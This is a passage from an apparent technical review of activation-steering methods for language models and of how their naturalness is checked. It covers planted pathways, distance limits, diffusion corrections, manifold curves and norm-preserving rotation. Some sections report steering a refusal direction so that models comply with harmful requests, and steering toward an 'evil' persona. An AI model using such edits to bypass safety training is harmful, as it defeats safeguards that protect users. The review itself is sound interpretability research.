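| GPT-2, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
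| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

HPC did well on every visible pathway, but this test is partly circular. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping the unit to that range switches it off, which is almost the same operation that defines a wrong-mechanism success. Liu and Chen therefore treat the visible pathways as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the informative test.

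Plain HPC was much weaker on in-range pathways in most cases. It checks neurons one at a time, so, like a count of autoencoder latents, it can miss an unnatural combination of ordinary values. Projection helped considerably in the Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task, but not on Qwen's gender task. The gender result is less certain because only 6 of the 24 configurations had enough wrong-mechanism successes to score.

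### Results in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied HPC to the original models, whose tasks also included naming the right person in sentences about Mary and John. An HPC above 1 means that clamping removed more than a typical natural logit difference. For full patches, difference-in-means edits and DAS, at most 0.8% of successful edits had an HPC above 1 in any model and task. Researchers use these kinds of edit most, so the result is somewhat reassuring.

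In a harder test, the restricted search could not use the direction that DAS normally finds or the directions in which activations vary most. If the genuine signal lay only in the excluded directions, any success would have to come from something other than that signal. With only the single most variable direction excluded, the search succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples in Pythia-6.9B, depending on the task. None of its 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. This fits the view that the genuine signal is spread over many directions, and supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about how often illusions occur.

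Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task and 10 of 71 on the gender task exceeded the threshold. All came from edits at the final token. These edits pushed normally active neurons out of range rather than activating silent ones. By local-PCA distance, they were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from natural activations as full patches at the same place, so in this case measuring distance would also have flagged them. Liu and Chen call them candidates because, without a planted pathway, they cannot confirm that the mechanism was wrong.

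In a positive control using models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways. The low counts in the other models are therefore good evidence against frequent reliance on neurons outside their natural range, but almost no evidence about unnatural combinations of in-range activations.

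### Limits of the planted pathways and of clamping

Planted pathways may differ from any that training creates. Liu and Chen set the thresholds just above natural values and made the units strong enough that a small overshoot shifts the logit difference by about 3. Such pathways are easy to trigger, which may help explain why edits that succeeded through the wrong mechanism lay so close to natural activations. Weaker pathways, or ones with higher thresholds, might need larger edits that a distance check would flag. The benchmark shows that distance checks can miss edits that work through the wrong mechanism, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

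Results for a single configuration can also be unstable. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and HPC's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.76. They therefore report averages over many configurations.

Clamping is itself an intervention and can put the model in a state that no text produces. Later layers may compensate for a clamped neuron or be disrupted by it, so the lost logit difference is only an estimate of how much the decision depended on unusual activity. Even natural runs contain some values outside the recorded ranges. For an edit at layer 2 of GPT-2, the nine later layers have 27,648 MLP neurons, and if each is out of range on 0.2% of prompts, clamping will change about 55 of them on an average natural prompt. Researchers should therefore also compute HPC for unedited prompts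 as a baseline.

HPC also covers only part of the model. It clamps MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss a pathway that runs through attention or another position. In the two largest models, Liu and Chen checked only about every other later layer.

Both benchmark tasks have two possible answers, and HPC relies on this to define natural runs "with the same output". When a model is steered to be less flattering, there is no such pair of answer tokens, and the change is spread over a whole reply. A researcher could take the natural ranges from replies that already avoid flattery, and replace the logit difference with the difference in log-probability between a flattering reply and a frank one. That version would have to be tested on its own planted pathways to show that it works.

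## How methods that promise natural steering were checked

Some steering methods build a standard of naturalness into the edit. They limit the edit's distance from natural activations, correct it with a model of those activations, move along a curve fitted through them, or keep the activation's length fixed. Such an edit passes at least one test of naturalness by construction, so the informative evidence comes from measures that weren't used to design it. Most of that evidence is about outputs, and some of it is good, but the papers introducing these methods rarely test whether the steered activations are typical by a second standard.

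### A limit on distance

In-Distribution Steering (IDS), a method from Vogels and colleagues, adds a difference-in-means vector at every token and every steered layer. Each time, it uses the greatest strength that keeps the activation's Mahalanobis distance within the 95th percentile for prompts that already elicit the behaviour.

The squared distance is a quadratic function of the steering strength α. Staying within the limit means that aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, and the greatest strength that satisfies this is

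α = (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a

Suppose that, after PCA and rescaling, the limit is a circle of radius 2 around the origin, and the steering vector has length one and points right. An activation at (−6, 1) moves 7.7 to the right and stops at (1.7, 1), on the far edge of the circle. An activation at (−6, 3) can't enter the circle, because steering doesn't change its height. The formula then has no real solution, so IDS uses α = −b/2a instead, which moves the activation to (0, 3), the closest it can get to the circle. This point is still outside the circle, so the edit is out of distribution by the method's own limit.

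Edits that do meet the limit end exactly on it, further out than about 95% of natural activations. Any one of these edited activations could be ordinary, but a natural sample would not lie entirely at that distance. The limit also covers only the 40% of the variance that PCA keeps. Vogels and colleagues' tests of these settings measured steering success, not naturalness. Steering worked best when PCA kept 30% to 42% of the variance, and a looser distance limit improved it slightly.

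The table averages results over six models and three open-ended tasks: making the model invent details, favour immediate rewards, and answer harmful requests. Among replies that lacked the behaviour without steering, success is the net share that gained it with steering, as judged by GPT-4.1. A negative value means steering made the behaviour rarer. MERA is an earlier method that raises the activation's component along the vector to a calibrated threshold.

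| Method | Success, all tasks | Perplexity, all tasks | Success, harmful requests | Perplexity, harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDS | 0.54 | 4.7 | 0.86 | 5.8 |
| Constant steering, strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 | 0.84 | 5.1 |
| Constant steering, strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 | 0.66 | 5.9 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 | −0.22 | 14.5 |

IDS had the most success overall, but its average rank on perplexity was third of the four. On harmful requests, constant steering at strength 1 succeeded almost as often and had lower perplexity on all six models. This is the experiment's closest comparison at equal effect, and it provides no evidence that the distance limit made the text more natural. IDS does seem to offer a strength that suits different tasks without retuning, since constant steering at strength 1 achieved little on the other two tasks.

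The comparison with MERA is less informative, because MERA's collapse on harmful requests may come from too much strength, which a simpler cap could also have prevented. Vogels and colleagues calibrated MERA's threshold on a spam-detection task, and on harmful requests its average strength in Gemma-2-2B was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for IDS. When the goal was to favour immediate rewards, IDS used the higher strength, and the two methods had nearly the same perplexity.

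GPT-4.1's judgments and perplexity are independent of the distance limit. On harmful requests, GPT-4.1 was also instructed to count collapsed or repetitive replies as failures, so success required some coherence. Neither measure tests whether the activations are natural in the 60% of the variance that IDS leaves unconstrained.

### A generative model as a correction

Luo and colleagues let the edit go wherever the steering vector takes it and then correct the result. They use a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. Theirs is called the Generative Latent Prior (GLP), and they trained it on one billion natural activations from web text. After adding αv, they:

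1. rescale the steered activation so that each coordinate has the mean and spread of natural data set to zero and one;
2. mix it with random noise ε in equal parts, z = 0.5h′ + 0.5ε;
3. let GLP remove the noise in 20 steps, and undo the rescaling.

The noise hides some detail, which GLP replaces with detail common among natural activations. GLP is trained to predict the difference between the noise and the clean activation, with squared error as the loss. This training uses no steered activations or ratings of the text.

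A simplified case shows which edits survive. Suppose natural activations are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of s along the direction of the push, measured after the rescaling. A perfect denoiser then keeps, on average, this share of the push:

s / √(s² + 1)

The correction keeps 95% of a push along a direction where the natural standard deviation, s, is 3, but only 10% where s is 0.1. It therefore mostly removes movement in directions where natural activations vary little. This is desirable if that movement is accidental damage, but if the wanted behaviour depends on such a direction, the correction removes the intended edit as well. The result can also still be atypical. With s at 0.1, the correction shrinks a push of 5 from 50 natural standard deviations to about 5.

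#### What the judges measured

In the main experiment, Luo and colleagues steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along 500 randomly chosen SAE decoder directions. A language-model judge scored the text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed each latent's description, and from 0 to 2 on fluency. Over a range of steering strengths, the correction improved the trade-off between the two scores. It also helped when they steered the instruction-tuned model towards three personas, one of them "evil", although GLP was trained only on the base model's activations.

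With the GLP correction, the steered text expressed the concept more at the same fluency. For the evil persona, steering at strength 3 with the correction produced text as fluent as steering at strength 2 without it. These results are evidence that GLP does more than undo the edit, because a correction that only weakened the steering would make the text more fluent but less expressive of the concept.

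However, that matched fluency was only 34 out of 100. In a separate sentiment test, the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation, so much of the benefit comes at strengths where ordinary steering has already done serious damage.

Concept and fluency ratings also don't measure whether the model did what the user asked. In one printed example, the model was given a cubic equation to solve while being steered towards proper nouns and dates. In its corrected reply, the model invented a history of the equation, with years, and never solved it. A judge could still rate that reply well on both scales.

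In an appendix, Luo and colleagues replace the language-model judge with a sentiment classifier and measure fluency by the unsteered model's average loss on the text. On 1,000 text openings, the correction again improved the trade-off for both positive and negative sentiment. The loss may understate the improvement because it does not penalise repetition. In examples matched at a loss of 2.6 nats per token, the uncorrected text kept repeating that the narrator had been a very good student, while the corrected text did not repeat itself.

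On a smaller Llama model, versions of GLP with 0.5 to 3.3 billion parameters produced better-rated steering as their training loss fell. Since the judge had no role in training, this suggests that a better model of natural activations makes a better correction. But the improvement could also arise because a poor denoiser damages every activation it handles, steered or not. Running each version on unsteered activations and subtracting the damage would help separate the two explanations.

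None of these experiments measures whether the corrected activations are natural. Luo and colleagues computed GLP's Fréchet distances on activations it generated from pure noise, not on steered activations it had corrected. GLP also handles each token separately and has no access to the prompt, so it can make an activation typical but cannot fit it to its context. Luo and colleagues suggest that giving GLP the original activation could reduce the loss of information.

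### Curves through natural activations

A third family of methods replaces the straight steering vector with a curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays, this curve forms a loop. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the activation with successive points along the curve. The baseline used points on the straight line between the Tuesday and Friday averages.

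They judged both by the model's outputs. For each answer, they averaged the natural output probabilities and fitted a second curve through those averages. They then measured how far the steered outputs strayed from it. For steered probabilities p and a point q on the output curve, the distance is

−ln Σ √(p_i q_i)

which is zero when the two agree. The score is the average distance to the nearest point on the output curve over the whole path.

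The test was also run in reverse, by searching for activations that would make the outputs follow the natural output curve and checking whether those activations followed the natural activation curve. In the table, an R² of 1 means a perfect match.

| Task | Output distance, curve | Output distance, straight line | R², search | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
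| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

On average, following the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to natural ones than following the straight line. Probability moved smoothly from one day to the next along the curve, but on the straight line it jumped between non-adjacent days, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single day.

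These scores show that the curve is better than the line, but not that its outputs are natural. Testing that would require the distances of individual unsteered outputs from the same curve. Taken literally, the average of 0.34 for weekdays corresponds to a typical overlap of about 71% between the steered and natural probabilities, while the 5.21 for ages corresponds to about 0.5%, so "natural" fits the weekdays much better than the ages.

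#### How independent the outputs are

The output check is partly independent because the model's own later layers turn the edited activation into probabilities. Fitting the activation curve does not force those layers to respond smoothly to points between the averages, so the test could have failed.

But the two curves come from the same kinds of prompts, grouped by the same answers. The curved path from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, which come from prompts where those days are the right answer. With only four layers left, it is not very surprising that the model then outputs "Wednesday" and "Thursday" in order. A third path, made of straight segments between neighbouring days, would show how much the smooth curve adds to passing through these averages. Limiting the search to the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most also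 makes the reverse test somewhat easier to pass.

The comparison applies only to partial steering, because both paths start and end at the same activations. Steering all the way from Tuesday to Friday gives the same result on either one. Both paths also put a generic "Friday" activation into a prompt whose right answer may be Monday, so the activation can be wrong for its context even if it is typical.

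Wurgaft and colleagues repeat the experiment on a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Their main output measure here is circular, because they compute the network's "output distribution" over positions from how close its activation is to the average activation for each position. Distances along the two curves correlate at 0.99, but both come from the same activations. The predicted frames are better evidence. Halfway along the straight line, the car is blurred or in an ambiguous place, whereas along the curve it moves smoothly up the hill.

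#### A known right answer

*The Shape of Beliefs* uses a stronger standard. The prompt is a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 of them Llama-3.2-1B predicts the next number with nearly the right mean and spread. Researchers can therefore calculate the correct output after an edit instead of estimating it from the model's behaviour.

The experiment steers activations to move the mean of the model's predictions from 300 towards 700, while the standard deviation should stay at 100. Steering along the straight line between the average activations for those two means spreads the predictions too widely by the time their mean reaches 500. Steering along a curve fitted through the natural activations for the means in between keeps the predictions close to the intended distribution. Checking only the mean would miss the excess spread. For example, an even mixture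 of the starting and final distributions also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224.

A variant steers along a curve through the directions of linear probes trained to recognise different means. It keeps the standard deviation steady only while the mean is between about 300 and 500, so following a curve isn't enough to keep it steady. The steered activations also come from the model's last layer, so there is hardly any later computation for the steering to disrupt.

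#### Why ordered concepts are a favourable setting

Days and numbers make this kind of test unusually easy. Researchers know the order in advance, every intermediate state has a name, and the model's next token shows the concept directly. Templates also produce many prompts that differ almost only in the day or number.

Wurgaft and colleagues used arbitrary words that the prompt arranged in a 5 × 5 grid. Steering along one axis of a fitted surface changed either the row or the column without changing the other. This result is more general because the model had to learn the arrangement from the prompt, but the researchers still knew the grid.

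None of this holds for flattery or refusal. There is no agreed sequence of replies between refusing and complying, and the behaviour unfolds over many tokens. Wurgaft and colleagues list abstract concepts and longer outputs as open problems. A researcher could still fit a curve through natural activations, but without a known sequence they would have little to compare the outputs with.

### Rotation at a fixed length

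Norm-preserving methods make a weaker promise, which is to change an activation's direction and leave its length alone. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, rotate activations within a fixed plane. One axis of the plane, b₁, is a difference-in-means direction for refusal. The other, b₂, comes from how that direction varies across layers. If P(h) is the part of the activation that lies in the plane, rotating it to the angle θ gives

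h′ = h − P(h) + ‖P(h)‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

An adaptive version rotates only those activations with a positive component along the refusal direction.

Rotating an activation preserves its length but can still move it out of distribution. In the earlier two-dimensional cloud, with a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along the other, (10, 0) is an ordinary activation at a Mahalanobis distance of 1. Rotating it by 90 degrees gives (0, 10), which has the same length but a Mahalanobis distance of 10. Vogels and colleagues note that rotation does not guarantee staying within the data distribution.

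Length is also a weak test here, because the models rescale each activation to a standard length before every attention and MLP block. Vu and Nguyen apply the rotation just after that step, but even an edit made before it would reach the block at the standard length. The formula's limit on the size of the edit may matter more. The edit can never be longer than twice ‖P(h)‖, so it stays small when the activation has only a small component in the plane.

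The experiments confirm that keeping an activation's length unchanged is not enough to keep the text coherent. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters wrote coherent text at every angle, but without the adaptive rule, two 3-billion-parameter models became incoherent over wide ranges of angles. Their text sometimes contained refusals in other languages, even though the prompts were in English. The adaptive rule kept perplexity lower and steadier, but Qwen2.5-3B still lost accuracy on benchmarks between 160 and 280 degrees.

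None of these checks uses the activation's length, so they are independent of the constraint. They are also fairly coarse. Each benchmark has 100 questions, so a score of 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 points, and the many small gains over the unsteered model may be noise. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect on refusal in five of the six models. This shows that the effect is specific to the chosen plane, but it doesn't show that rotating within that plane is natural.

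When rotation made the model comply with harmful requests, the perplexity of its replies under the unsteered model fell below the baseline. Vu and Nguyen take this as a sign that safety training hides harmful replies without removing them. But refusals tend to be shorter, which can itself raise perplexity, so a comparison of replies of equal length would be more convincing.

### A fitted curve for the damage

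If leaving the manifold is what makes strong steering harmful, the damage should grow with the distance from it. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer a formula based on this idea. For each prompt they take two prepared answers, one that shows the concept and one that shows its opposite. Writing loss₊ and loss₋ for the model's total loss on each, they define

preference = loss₋ − loss₊

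utility = ln(U / (1 − U)), with U = e^(−loss₊) + e^(−loss₋)

Preference is how strongly the model favours the first answer over the second. U is the probability that the model gives either answer, which the paper treats as the probability of a coherent and relevant reply.

They then assume that natural activations lie near a manifold and that the rest of the model handles an activation less reliably the further it is from there. They represent this reliability by

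D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/w)^(−r)

D is 1 when the strength α equals α₀ and falls on either side, at a rate that depends on w and r. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of α₀, w and r. Utility is a linear function of D. Preference is a linear function of α multiplied by D, plus a constant. This explains why increasing the strength first shifts preference steadily and then stops working.

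The curves fit well on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, with R² above 0.95 in most settings and never below 0.83. Xu and colleagues interpret α₀ as the strength at which the steering line meets the manifold, and w as a sign of how fast the line leaves it. But they fit the curves using only output probabilities and did not measure how far any activation was from the manifold, so the formula describes the damage from steering but assumes the manifold exists.

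A good fit is also easy to get here, because the utility curve has eight adjustable parameters and the data form a smooth peak near zero that flattens out on both sides. Many other functions could fit that shape. The same formula fits fine-tuned weights about as well as steering vectors, which suggests that it captures a general pattern in how outputs degrade.

Utility can fall without any damage to the model. If the losses on the two answers are 2 and 4, preference is 2 and utility is about −1.7. If both losses rise by 1, preference stays at 2 and utility drops to −2.8. The drop is the same whether the lost probability went to gibberish or to an equally good third answer.

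A researcher could test the manifold account by measuring how quickly each of many steering vectors moves activations away from natural ones, predicting w from that, and checking whether utility falls as predicted on new vectors. Xu and colleagues instead use their analysis to design a training objective, SPLIT, which keeps the loss on both answers low while widening the gap between them. For steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B, SPLIT had a combined *AxBench* score of 1.65, compared with 1.56 for the best of the other training methods. SPLIT never uses a distance from natural activations, so it could work even if the manifold account is wrong.

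### Corrections that certify themselves

The circularity of testing an SAE edit with the same SAE extends to every learned model of natural activations. Suppose a correction C moves each activation to the nearest point on a surface fitted to natural data. Correcting a second time changes nothing:

C(C(h)) = C(h)

Projecting activations onto a surface puts every one of them at distance zero from it, including one that started as random noise. If the surface is wrong somewhere, the projection moves activations to the wrong place, but their distance from the surface is still zero and doesn't reveal the error. GLP is not an exact projection, but using it to check its own corrections has the same weakness. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high diffusion loss could flag unusual activations. That would be useful for checking edits made by other methods, but it would be a poor test of edits that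 GLP has already corrected.

A correction can also make activations look natural by undoing the edit. If it undoes the edit completely, it restores the original activation, which passes every test of naturalness but has no effect on behaviour. Partial undoing is harder to notice. Suppose steering raises a concept rating from 0.2 to 1.2, and a correction lowers it to 0.4 while bringing the activations much closer to natural ones. The corrected edit should be compared with an uncorrected edit weak enough to score 0.4 as well. If both are equally close to natural activations, the correction is no better than weaker steering.

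A method can produce good outputs without aiming for naturalness, so good outputs also do not show that naturalness was responsible. *Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLAS, the multi-step method in the SteerScope comparison. Its training rewards the model for writing example texts that express the concept and includes no penalty for leaving the natural activations. On concepts it had not seen in training, FLAS had a combined *AxBench* score of 1.02 on Gemma-2-2B, against 0.76 for prompting, and 1.11 on Gemma-2-9B, against 1.09 for prompting. Instruction-following and fluency also held up over a wide range of steering strengths, where constant steering collapsed.

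The combined score can hide the loss of relevance that SteerScope found for FLAS, but FLAS's fluency shows that steering can avoid the usual collapse at high strengths without any constraint on naturalness. Jin and colleagues find that the method's paths through activation space are curved and differ from token to token. These paths may follow the natural manifold or leave it without disrupting the later layers, and the *AxBench* ratings would be the same either way.
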